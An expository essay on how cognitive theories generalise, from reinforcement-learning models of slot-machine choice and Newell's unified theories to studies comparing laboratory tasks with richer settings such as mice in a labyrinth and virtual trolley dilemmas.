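# General theories of cognition across natural behaviour, and what AI can contribute to them

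## What a cognitive theory is and what it means for one to generalise

Cognitive science, the study of mind and intelligence, took shape in the mid-1950s, when researchers in several fields began to describe thinking as a kind of computation. It draws on philosophy, psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics and anthropology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996), its central hypothesis is that the mind holds representations, much like a computer's data structures, and runs procedures on them, much like algorithms. Psychologists in the field mainly run laboratory experiments, in which they give people, often undergraduates earning course credit, a controlled task and record their choices, speed and mistakes.

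Psychologists use such records to build theories of particular mental abilities, such as remembering a list or learning which of two options pays better. Most theories start as sentences. "People repeat actions that were rewarded" is a sensible theory, but it leaves open how much a single reward counts, how long its effect lasts, and how often people do something else anyway, so two psychologists can both accept it and expect different behaviour. A cognitive model is a theory of a mental ability written as equations or a program, which specifies these details so that the theory makes exact predictions.

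Turning a verbal theory into a program is a bigger step than it looks. In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin distinguish between a theory's verbal description, its formal specification and code that runs. Their example is a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Almost everyone learned the formula for the area of a circle at school, but people are still surprised that the single pizza is more food (254 square inches against 226) because they haven't worked out what the formula implies. The written-out model also has faults, since it ignores crust and the ease of sharing, but anyone can see these omissions and change the rule.

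Researchers tend to test a model on a paradigm, which is a standard experimental task that many studies share. One example is choosing repeatedly between two slot machines.

The usual answer to what a theory of such a task should explain comes from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, described a supermarket cash register at three levels. The top level is the problem the device solves, and why that is the right problem. The register adds because addition is the operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a returned item cancels out. The middle level is the procedure, such as writing numbers in base ten and carrying from right to left. The bottom level is the physical machinery, such as wires or a child with a pencil. The levels are only loosely connected, so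 a researcher can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human vision showed that the brain does not use it. They wrote a new procedure and kept their account of the problem.

### A learner and two slot machines

*Reinforcement learning with Marr* (2016) calls learning from reward the "poster child" for Marr's scheme. The problem is to get as much reward as possible from options that yield unknown amounts. Simple procedures exist for this, and neuroscientists have found brain signals that resemble the quantities in those procedures.

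Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, work through a version in which a participant makes 1,000 choices between two machines. One machine pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The participant knows neither figure. In the standard model the learner keeps a value, Q, for each machine, which is a running estimate of what it pays. After each play the value of the chosen machine changes:

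Q_new = Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, 1 for a payout and 0 for nothing. The prediction error, r − Q, is how far the outcome was above or below the estimate. The learning rate, a, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of that error is added to the estimate. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 it becomes equal to the latest outcome. If a is 0.3, both machines start at 0.5, and machine A pays out, then A's estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5), which is 0.65.

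A second rule turns values into choices. For two machines it is the logistic function:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(Q_A − Q_B)))

The number b is the choice sensitivity, often called "inverse temperature" in the literature. When b is 0, the learner chooses either machine with equal probability. When b is very large, the learner almost always chooses the machine with the higher value. When b is 3 and machine A's value is 0.15 higher, the learner chooses A with probability 0.61. The vague claim that the learner repeats what paid off is now a numerical prediction that we can test against the next choice.

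Researchers fit a and b by searching for the values that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. A good fit alone is weak evidence for a model. Wilson and Collins imagine a "model" with one parameter per choice, each recording what the person did, which would fit perfectly but could not predict any new choices. Researchers therefore test a model's predictions on held-out data, which they did not use to fit it.

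The score is the log-likelihood. For each held-out choice, take the probability that the model gave to the machine the person really picked, take its natural logarithm, and add up the results. Here are three held-out choices by an invented person, starting just after that first payout:

| Choice | Value of A | Value of B | Person picks | Model's probability for that pick | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
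| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | A, which pays nothing | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.50 | B, which pays 1 | 0.53 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.65 | B | 0.64 | −0.44 |

The total is −1.56. Scores closer to zero are better, and tossing a coin would score −2.08, so the model predicted these choices better than chance. If the person had gone back to A on the third choice, the total would have been −2.15, slightly worse than chance. Three choices are too few to judge a model, which is one reason experiments use hundreds. No model can be expected to score zero if people choose partly at random, and nobody knows in advance how close to zero the best possible model could come.

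A model can fit the data better than a rival and still fail to reproduce the behaviour of interest. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a reward learner on a task in which the good option later turns bad. A model that ignores reward and just repeats earlier choices fitted the learner's choices better than a model that stays after a win and switches after a loss, because the learner repeated itself a lot. But the repeating model cannot switch when the good option turns bad, which is the behaviour the task is designed to test. Careful modellers therefore also have the fitted model do the task on its own and check that it behaves like the participants.

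### Four ways to generalise

Generalisability is how far a finding or model holds for people, stimuli, tasks and settings other than those tested. The term covers four different achievements, which the slot machines help to distinguish.

Generalising to new people is the easiest to test. Researchers fit the model to some participants and score it on others who played the same machines. Generalising to new stimuli means changing what participants see or how the options pay, while keeping the rules the same. For example, pictures of flowers might replace the machines, or the payouts might change to 45% and 55%. Generalising to a new task means changing the rules. The better machine might switch without warning, or participants might have to learn the correct answer for each of several pictures at once.

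The fourth achievement is to hold outside the laboratory. Someone deciding between two cafés may go days between visits and could also choose other cafés. The coffee may be good on a day when the friend they meet there is in a bad mood, and no screen displays a 1 or a 0. The equations cannot make any prediction here until somebody decides what the options are and what counts as the reward, r. In the experiment, the experimenter had already made both decisions.

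The simple model first has problems when it is applied to a new task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in a single session. In one, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was often misleading. In another, they looked for gold coins in two boxes, and the good box changed sides at unpredictable moments. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures, from feedback that was always accurate. If the learning rate is a trait of the person, it should be about the same in all three tasks. But the average learning rate after a good outcome was 0.22 for the butterflies, 0.77 for the boxes and 0.07 for the pictures.

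Under the update rule, with both values at 0.5 and a choice sensitivity of 3, one reward would raise the chance of repeating a choice to 0.76 at the boxes' learning rate and to 0.53 at the pictures' rate. A person's learning rate in one task also did not help to predict their rate in another. Decision noise (roughly, the reverse of choice sensitivity) carried over in part. Some of the spread in learning rates surely comes from the models, because each task had its own best-fitting one. The model for the picture task included a separate working-memory component, which probably accounts for much of the fast learning there and leaves little for the learning rate to capture. But this hardly justifies the usual practice of comparing learning rates between studies as if they measured a fixed trait such as height. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*,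 a meta-analysis, describes generalisation across tasks and samples as a core assumption of computational psychiatry, and found that every parameter varied with the study it came from.

Marr's levels allow a less pessimistic reading. Fast learning works well when the good box keeps moving, while slow learning works well when the butterflies' preferences are stable and the feedback is noisy, because single outcomes then mean little. No fixed value of a covers both tasks, but a theory in which people adjust their learning rate to how quickly the world changes might. The original theory would then be wrong about the procedure but could still be right about the problem people are solving.

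Models sometimes generalise from one task to another. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) applies one decision model to two well-known tests of attention and control. In the flanker task, people respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. In the AX-CPT, the right response to a letter depends on the letter before it. The paper took the model's parameters from earlier work on the flanker task and kept them the same for the AX-CPT, except for those that describe each task's timing and response options. The model reproduced the broad pattern of human reaction times and errors across trial types. This is a stricter test of generalisation than fitting the model to each task separately, but less strict than predicting individual held-out responses.

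Success with new people is weak evidence that a model will work outside the laboratory, because such a test changes only the people. The two options, the instant feedback and the fixed payouts stay the same, and the model may depend on any of them. Even a study with a thousand participants samples only one task. Even small changes to the setup can alter a result. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* concerns a popular paradigm for telling planning apart from habit. It reports that other researchers re-analysed existing data from that paradigm and found that the models ranked differently on data collected online and on data from a version with shocks, although the task was nominally the same.

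Marr had seen a larger failure of this kind in early computer vision. Researchers restricted themselves to matte white toy blocks on a black background, and their programs exploited the fact that every edge was straight and worked reasonably well. The researchers hoped their solutions would extend to richer scenes, but the solutions did not.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in his post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that most cognitive models solve a single simple paradigm, which limits what we can learn from them. A reader replied that most experimenters aren't trying to build a complete model of vision or memory. They want to isolate one property of a mind that already has a lifetime of varied experience, and the reader argued that an artificial stimulus is often the best tool for that. This seems right about experiments, but it doesn't resolve the problem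 with theories, because a theory of learning is supposed to explain learning in general, even if it was only tested on slot machines.

### Foundation models, fine-tuning and benchmarks

A theory meant to hold across many tasks needs a model that can do many tasks. The two equations above cannot process photographs or written instructions, but some AI systems can. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the name "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of uses. Today's foundation models are large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The language model GPT-3, an early example, has 175 billion of these numbers, compared with two in the slot-machine learner.

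Developers can adapt such a network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data so that its numbers shift to suit the new task. This is similar to fitting a and b, except that the network starts with what it learned from the broad data. If the narrower data are people's choices between slot machines, the researcher can score the fine-tuned network on held-out choices with the same log-likelihood as before.

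A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tests on which different models are scored in the same way. It makes results comparable and stops modellers from choosing a test that suits them. Lampinen's post calls this habit "setting your own homework". For example, a researcher who thinks the mind runs on logic designs a logic puzzle, and the logic program does well on it. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) argues for models that perform the same tasks as people in large and varied worlds. It also points out that a widely adopted benchmark shows others that experts think the problem is worth solving.

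A foundation model might predict human choices in fifty tasks without explaining why people make them, so predictive success alone does not make it a theory. A two-parameter learning model is easy to understand but may hold for little beyond the experimental paradigm it was built for. Allen Newell complained in 1973 that piecemeal studies of this kind would not add up to an account of the mind. The question is whether one theory can cover many natural behaviours, and whether AI can help find and test it.

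## Why theories came to cover narrow tasks

Before Newell, the Berkeley psychologist Egon Brunswik had made a similar complaint, arguing in the 1940s and 1950s that other psychologists followed the rules of sampling for people but not for stimuli. They knew that five students might be unusual, so they tested more people and used statistics to estimate how much the result would vary in another group. But they showed everyone the same few stimuli, which they had made up themselves, and assumed that the result held for stimuli in general. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, called this a double standard.

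His alternative was representative design, in which experimenters sample situations from the environment just as they sample people from a population. Brunswik argued that even sizes can be sampled this way, because people attend to only some of the endless things that could be measured, such as a house, a brick or the gap between two bricks. The sizes of the things a person looks at have a typical range, and their logarithms seemed to follow roughly a bell curve.

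Brunswik tried the method on size constancy, our ability to see a friend as the same size when she walks away, although her image on the retina shrinks. In an ordinary vision laboratory, the experimenter chooses the objects, their distances and their colours, and decides whether participants use one eye or both. Brunswik's study instead followed a student through her normal days, and at intervals she judged the size of whatever she was looking at. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his view that the resulting sample was perhaps not perfectly representative of life, but was more varied than "any laboratory design could hope to be".

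Such a sample lets a researcher estimate, with a margin of error, how well perception works in everyday surroundings. Brunswik points out that the sample also includes the occasional bad failure alongside the successes (reproduced in Brunswik Society, 2022). A psychologist who studies only illusions sees little except failures and can't tell how common they are.

Varying more factors at once doesn't solve the problem. Psychologists were then taking up factorial designs, which test combinations of several factors, and Brunswik warned that these did not guarantee representativeness. An experimenter can easily give equal weight to a combination people meet every day and one they never meet.

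Brunswik acknowledged in his preface that fully carrying out representative design would require new mathematics and joint projects on a scale unheard of in experimental psychology, and that his own studies were only a small start. He died soon after finishing the manuscript.

### What happened to "ecological validity"

Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity", by which he meant a property of cues, not of experiments. Our eyes receive cues, such as how high up an object appears in the scene, and from these we judge facts about the world, such as how far away the object is. The ecological validity of a cue is the correlation between the cue and the fact. If we measured height in the scene and distance for a thousand objects in ordinary places, a correlation of 0.6 would make height a useful clue to distance, while a correlation of zero would make it worthless. These measurements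 don't need a participant, and Brunswik described one such study as "psychological research without a subject".

"Ecological validity" now usually refers to how much an experiment resembles real life. Ulric Neisser, a leading cognitive psychologist, did much to spread this use. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, set out the case he made in 1978, when he opened a conference on practical aspects of memory. He complained that a century of laboratory work had discovered little that wouldn't be obvious to a kindergarten child. He said psychologists had neglected questions that people actually ask, such as why we remember so little of early childhood. He also doubted that findings about lists of unrelated words would carry over to daily life, where little resembles them. The speech was already somewhat out of date, since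 the same conference included talks on eyewitnesses, memory aids and brain damage. Ten years later Neisser said that if a memory phenomenon was interesting, quite a few people were probably studying it.

The new meaning of "ecological validity" has caused a lot of trouble. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, found that researchers apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories, methods and data, mostly without defining it. They agree with earlier critics that psychologists confused two of Brunswik's ideas, the validity of a cue and the representative design of an experiment. As a result, a reviewer can criticise almost any study for "low ecological validity", and the study's author has no agreed way to answer.

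They trace the same quarrel back to the 1890s. Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that nobody could expect a cat to behave naturally in a small enclosure. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situation unnatural without saying what made it unsuitable for the purpose.

Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the context they care about instead of appealing to the "real world". They cite a study in which two people baking a cake together seldom looked at each other. The study's researchers conceded that they could not say how much people look at each other in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues suggest speaking of cake-baking attention and waiting-room attention, and hope that comparing many such contexts will reveal what they share.

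This is good advice for reporting a study, but it could leave psychology with a separate theory for each context. Brunswik's method avoids that risk because it requires the researcher to specify the full range of situations the theory covers and then sample from all of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts the change of meaning more readily, on the grounds that ideas evolve, but it too warns that researchers use the term as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's.

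### Newell's twenty questions

Brunswik worried about stimuli, but Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon, was more concerned with whether results build on one another. He commented on the papers at a symposium, and he thought they were excellent, and that bothered him. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) asked what psychology would have if all the speakers went on producing papers just as good until they retired.

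Newell began with a list of 59 phenomena, which he had written down in a few minutes. For example, people recall the last few words of a list especially well, and they take longer to recognise a shape the further it is rotated. Each discovery had led to many follow-up experiments. To explain the phenomena, psychologists posed questions with two possible answers, and he listed 24 of these, such as whether a trait is due to nature or nurture, whether the mind searches memory one item at a time or all at once, and whether there is one memory store or two. His title compares this approach to a parlour game in which each yes or no narrows down the answer. He thought psychologists had grown tired of the questions without ever settling them.

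Newell's example came from a new issue of *Science*. When people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same moments, three others in the right, they find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them pair by pair. In 1958 Donald Broadbent had explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears, and hundreds of papers followed. The new article proposed instead that items fade from memory, and that the order of reporting affects how long each one fades before it is reported. Whichever explanation was right, Newell was troubled that a single result could be used to challenge a large body of work without having to account for the rest of it.

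He traced part of the problem to the fact that people can do the same task by different methods, depending on their goals, what they know and small details of the payoffs. A psychologist who doesn't know which method a person is using can't predict their behaviour. His rule was therefore never to average over methods. Suppose five people each learn an answer in one sudden step, the first person on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on. The share of correct answers climbs steadily from 20% to 100%, which looks like gradual learning even though nobody in the group learned gradually. The same mistake is possible with the slot-machine models, because one learning rate fitted to a mixed group might describe nobody in it.

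Newell also pointed to an example from the symposium of an error narrowly avoided. David Klahr had measured how quickly people can tell how many dots are on a screen. At one stage of the analysis, each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When Klahr looked at a single person and removed the trials on which the eyes moved, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

The other missing piece was what Newell called the control structure, which determines what the mind does next. A programming language needs basic operations, such as adding two numbers, and rules for what order to run them in, when to repeat them and when to stop. Psychologists had been proposing the operations without the rules. Newell's main example was a model he admired, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 account of human memory, which describes separate memory stores and precisely fits data from several tasks. It left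 out the control structure, so its users had to make up a new model for each task. Without a control structure, someone could always suggest another way people might have done the task, and no experiment could settle which way was right.

Newell offered three remedies. One was to build complete processing models, which are programs that carry out the experimental task. A flow chart didn't count, because nobody can run it. Another was to take one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it, so that every experiment has to fit with the others. Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication came close. It modelled how people work out problems like 17 × 638 in their heads, and took the model's numbers, such as the time needed to fetch something from memory, from separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the model fitted. Newell answered the objection that chess leaves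 out much of mental life by saying that no task is universal.

The remaining remedy was to keep the small tasks but write one program to do them all. The program would have to take in the instructions for each experiment, as a participant does. He suggested a standard intelligence test as one possible target.

A single program is valuable because it limits the theorist's choices. Suppose memory experiments show that the program can hold four items at once. A theorist who models only arithmetic could choose whatever limit fits the arithmetic data, but a theorist who uses one program for both must use four. If four doesn't work for arithmetic, part of the theory is wrong. More recently, advocates of integrative experiment design have revived Newell's complaint and proposed changing the experiments as well as the theories.

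### Simon's reply

Six years after the symposium, Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, answered that the game could be won. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he made a related case, denying that psychology goes round in circles, with each school destroying the last. He noted that psychologists still used Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory data from 1885, and that the if-then rules in their computer programs descended from the behaviourists' stimulus-response links.

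His best example is a small law about memory span, the longest list a person can repeat back straight away. One line of experiments had shown that material lasts about 2,000 milliseconds in short-term memory unless the person rehearses it. Others had shown that it takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar chunk, such as a word, and about 80 to pronounce each syllable. Together these give

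2,000 = 300C + 80S

where C is the number of chunks in the longest list and S is the number of syllables. A one-syllable word uses up 380 milliseconds, so people should manage about five of them. A three-syllable word uses up 540, so they should manage fewer than four.

These results add up, because numbers from separate experiments predict the result of another. A modeller can also take these numbers from one task to the next, unlike the learning rates that Eckstein and colleagues measured. But the law covers only one kind of task, and Simon was content with separate programs for solving problems, learning lists of words and understanding physics questions, which he called models of middle range. He thought such models already let psychologists organise large bodies of data. They don't explain how one mind does all these things, which was Newell's question.

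### Soar, ACT-R and the hand-written model

Newell spent much of his later career on the single program. He used a production system, a set of if-then rules that act on a working memory, to supply the control structure he had found missing. The program finds a rule whose "if" part matches the contents of working memory and carries out its "then" part. This changes the memory, and the program looks for the next match.

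Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* presented a system of this kind called Soar. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a program that models the fixed machinery all mental tasks are thought to share. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) lists what Soar had modelled: quick responses to signals, typing, learning a skill through practice, logic puzzles, checking a sentence against a picture, following instructions, and how children's understanding of a balance beam develops. Newell admitted that the treatments varied in depth and adequacy. He presented Soar as one example of a unified theory and wanted it to have several rivals.

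*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) cites a count of about 50 active cognitive architectures. The best-known rival is John Anderson's ACT-R, which combines if-then rules with numerical quantities. For instance, each memory has an activation level that affects how quickly and reliably the program can retrieve it.

Neither system could do a new experiment until a modeller wrote rules for it. An architecture is like a computer with its programming language, and the rules are the program. For the two slot machines, one modeller might write the rule "if the last play paid, choose that machine again". Another might write rules that recall the last few payouts and compare them. Both sets of rules run on the same architecture but predict different choices. If the predictions fail, the modeller can rewrite the rules and leave the architecture alone,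 so the failure is only weak evidence against the general theory.

Newell anticipated this in 1973, when he noted that almost any method can be programmed within a given control structure. He hoped that a large and varied set of tasks would reveal the right control structure, since each one makes some methods slow or demanding of memory. That is a sensible test, but it requires a great many hand-written models. If the program could have read the instructions and worked out its own method, as he first proposed, the modeller would have lost most of this freedom. Soar made some progress towards taking instructions, but no program of that period could read the instructions for an arbitrary experiment and then do it.

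According to *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Newell's arguments also failed to deal with the difficulties that beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, and with "irrelevant specification". A program needs thousands of details before it will run, many of them unrelated to the theory, so when its behaviour matches people's, it's hard to know which details are responsible. A commentary on Newell's book, *Problem spaces language and connectionism issues for cognition* (1992), questioned whether the mind is a single machine. Soar treats thinking as a search through a problem space, a set of possible situations and the moves that lead from one to another. The commentary proposed instead that the mind consists of many distinct modules, few of which work this way, and that language learning is a strong candidate for one that doesn't. If so, psychological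 theories are narrow partly because the mind itself is made of separate parts.

The book also listed criteria for a unified theory, such as operating in real time, using language and learning from experience. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model fine-tuned on human choices and claims that the model meets most of these criteria. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes this.

### The case for narrow tasks

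Many psychologists thought narrow tasks were the right ones. In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) criticise the study of memory in everyday settings by imagining an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members would rather watch pastry rise than work with test tubes, which they consider unnatural. Banaji and Crowder also ask why psychologists should let a layperson, "Aunt Martha", decide which questions matter.

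Banaji and Crowder make a useful distinction between lifelike methods and conclusions that generalise. Ideally a study would have both, but when it can't, they prefer an artificial method with general conclusions to a lifelike method without them. They describe early research on whether people remember pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Studies of real memories, such as those of a Christmas vacation, typically found that they do. Studies using material made up in the laboratory found that people remember both pleasant and unpleasant material better than neutral material. The result with real memories could be due solely to people going over their happy memories more often.

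Douglas Mook's 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity* had made the more basic argument that many experiments are meant to test a theory's predictions under certain conditions, not to estimate what happens in daily life. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth "mother" even when a wire one gave the milk. Monkeys don't encounter either in the wild, but the result still counts against the theory that infants love their mothers only because mothers feed them.

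Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended artificial stimuli in vision research on similar grounds in *In Praise of Artifice* (2005). In a photograph of a forest, brightness, edges and texture all change together, so it's hard to tell which of them a brain cell responds to. Vision researchers often use blurry striped discs called Gabor patches instead. As Holleman and colleagues explain, an experimenter can set the width, angle and contrast of the stripes separately. Researchers can then use photographs to test whether a model built from these experiments works on ordinary scenes.

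Artificial experiments are better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. One counterexample, such as Harlow's monkeys, is enough to refute a claim, but a psychologist has to test a claim in other settings to support it.

Some laboratory findings have passed that check. In 1897 Adolf Jost reported that 24 repetitions of a list of nonsense syllables led to about three times as much recall when he spread them over twelve days instead of three. Kvavilashvili and Ellis note that later researchers found the same advantage for spelling lists, lectures on statistics and post office workers learning to type postcodes. The finding carried over even though nonsense syllables are very unlike what people learn in everyday life. But Kvavilashvili and Ellis add that such examples were relatively few, partly because memory researchers seldom tried to repeat their findings outside the laboratory.

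### Why the habit lasted

The need for control is the best-supported cause of narrow research. Surveys from 1993, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis cite, found that even researchers who called for naturalistic methods did most of their work in the laboratory. They had learned from experience that results were hard to interpret without control. In some early studies, people had to remember to post a card or make a phone call on a certain day. The experimenter couldn't tell whether someone who didn't call had forgotten or just couldn't be bothered, or whether someone who did call had used a calendar.

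Narrow tasks probably also spread because they are quicker and cheaper to study. A student can make hundreds of choices between two slot machines in an hour, in return for course credit, while Brunswik's representative design requires a researcher to go out and collect the situations. His preface is good evidence that this was expensive, but not of how many psychologists would have used the design if it had been cheap. Lack of money sometimes had the opposite effect. Some memory researchers thought that everyday topics became popular in the 1980s partly because funds for basic research were shrinking.

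The idea that journals reward single effects is closer to conjecture. Newell's evidence was one article he came across by chance, which shows that a leading journal would publish a paper on a single effect but not that it would have rejected a broader one. Specialisation is also a plausible cause, since someone who has spent ten years on short-term memory has little reason to build a model that can also play chess. But narrow theories could equally have caused specialisation, because researchers without a shared theory have little reason to read each other's work.

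There was also a technical obstacle that even perfect incentives would not have removed. In 1973 Newell asked for one program that could take the instructions for many experiments and do them all, but nobody knew how to build it when his book came out in 1990.

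## Experiments that compare laboratory tasks with natural settings

Psychologists can check whether narrow tasks mislead them by testing the same ability in a simple setting and in a richer one. The results often differ, but the cause is hard to identify because a richer setting usually changes several things at once.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Neuroscientists often study decisions with a two-choice task. In one version, a mouse has to turn a small steering wheel to the right when a light appears on its left. The rule is simple, but the mouse needs about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks before it stops improving. Even then it gets only about 83% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

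In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested mice in a setting closer to a burrow. They connected an ordinary cage to a dark maze, opened the entrance in the evening and left each mouse alone for seven hours. The tunnels forked at 63 T-junctions and ended in 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water when the mouse poked it, and then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten other mice had water in their cage and none in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

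All ten thirsty mice found the spout in less than 2,000 seconds. The direct route from the entrance requires the right choice at six junctions, with three options at each, and the mice learned it after about ten rewards. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips to the water had no wrong turns. To check whether the mice were following a scent trail, the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees for four mice that knew the route. A trail would now have led to the opposite dead end, but three of the four went to the water first.

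In their abstract, Rosenberg and colleagues report that mice learn 1,000 times faster in the maze than in two-choice tasks, but they give higher ratios in their discussion. They measure learning in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. In the maze, six choices among three options amount to 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5 bits, while the two-choice wheel task is worth one bit at most. A mouse in the maze therefore learns about ten bits from ten rewards, while a mouse at the wheel may need 5,000 rewards to learn one bit, so the ratio of bits per reward is 5,000. The ratio of bits per hour is 6,000.

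These ratios are all based on rewards or hours, and neither is a fair measure of experience. A mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, nearly all of them unrewarded. If each decision counts as a trial, the mouse learns ten bits in about 2,000 trials, or one bit per 200 trials, compared with one bit per 10,000 trials at the wheel. The maze mouse still learns faster, but only by a factor of 50.

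Two studies give good reason to count the unrewarded decisions. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up in a reconfigurable labyrinth. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse is working out the layout of its surroundings. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* similarly reports that mice learn the shortest way to shelter while exploring, before anything has threatened them.

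The two tasks differ in other ways too. The water in the labyrinth stays in one place, so the same turns always work, while the light changes sides and the mouse has to learn an arbitrary link between light and wheel. Mice run through tunnels in the wild, but they don't turn wheels. Nobody handled the mice in the labyrinth or decided when a trial began. The wheel figures also come from other laboratories, so no mouse did both tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain areas usually thought to support fast learning, could still learn the labyrinth, though they started later because they explored less efficiently. The labyrinth and the wheel may well depend on different abilities, in which case a ratio of their learning speeds doesn't mean much.

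The labyrinth is more useful for testing models. In the slot-machine model, each outcome moves an estimate by a fixed share of the error. But at least five of the ten thirsty mice changed their behaviour abruptly. One found the spout after 75 seconds, and at 1,380 seconds its rate of rewards suddenly rose fivefold. At 2,070 seconds it started taking long, direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze about five times as often as before. The average over all ten mice looks smooth and hides these abrupt changes, a problem Newell described. Most mice also ran straight home from a dead end on their first trip into the maze, before they had any successes to learn from, and usually by a different route from the one they had taken in.

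A cleaner test of whether fast learning is general keeps the animals and the goal the same and changes only the maze. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* did this with eight mice and four layouts. The mice took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience of each layout.

### Memory after a search

People often look for things in a kitchen but seldom try to memorise its contents. Helbing and colleagues (2020), in *Search superiority*, compared these two tasks in realistic indoor scenes in virtual reality. People remembered both the objects and their locations better after searching than after trying to memorise them, even though the searchers did not know that a memory test would follow.

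Carvalho and Lampinen cite this result as a case where behaviour changes under naturalistic conditions. That is only partly right, because the experiment compared two instructions, both in lifelike virtual rooms. It didn't test either instruction in a plain laboratory display.

According to the review *Keeping it real*, people remember objects better after searching for them than after memorising them, but this advantage shrinks when the objects don't appear in a meaningful scene, or when people have too little time to connect an object with its surroundings. This suggests that searchers benefit from using what they know about rooms. Someone looking for a kettle, for example, checks the worktop first, and the worktop then helps them remember the kettle. Even without a meaningful scene, people remembered the objects they had searched for at least as well as those they had memorised.

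Virtual reality does not improve memory by itself. In *Using a flashlight-contingent window paradigm to investigate visual search and object memory*, people searched for objects either in virtual reality or on a computer screen. They later recognised 58% of the objects from virtual reality and 67% of those from the screen. Whether an object had been a target mattered far more, as people recognised 82% of targets and 43% of the other objects. *Enriched environments enhance the development of explicit memory* compared a plain sequence-learning task with a version in a rich virtual environment. People learned about the same amount in both, but could consciously recall more of it after the rich version. According to *The survival processing advantage in memory using virtual reality*, some earlier studies found that a feeling of "being there" helps memory, some found no benefit and one found harm.

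### Pushing a man off a bridge

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people who read this story say they wouldn't push him. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave some participants the written story and put others on a virtual bridge with a headset and joystick. Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Moral Actions*, then added physical resistance. In one experiment, participants read 15 dilemmas and answered by pushing or pulling a robot arm. In the other, they stood on the virtual bridge and pushed a warm silicone sculpture of a man's back.

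Reviews sometimes run the results together, so here they are separately:

| Experiment | How people acted | Sacrificed one person | Readers who called it acceptable | Readers who said they would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, first (40 people) | Joystick, virtual bridge | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, second (60 people) | Joystick, virtual bridge | 63% | 10% | 10% |
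| Francis and colleagues, 2017, first (40 people) | Robot arm, written dilemmas | 54% | 33% | 41% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2017, second (25 people) | Sculpture, virtual bridge | 56% | 10% (2016 data) | 10% (2016 data) |

The percentages for the robot arm are averages over all 15 dilemmas, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The gap between 54% and 41% also fell just short of statistical significance.

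The virtual bridge changed the wording as well as the setting, so the difference in responses may not mean that people say one thing and do another. The written story gave equal weight to the man's death and the five people's rescue, while the voice in the headset told participants that they could push the man "if you want to save the people", which may well have nudged some of them to push. In the second 2016 experiment, the people on the virtual bridge also happened to score higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, although those scores did not predict who pushed.

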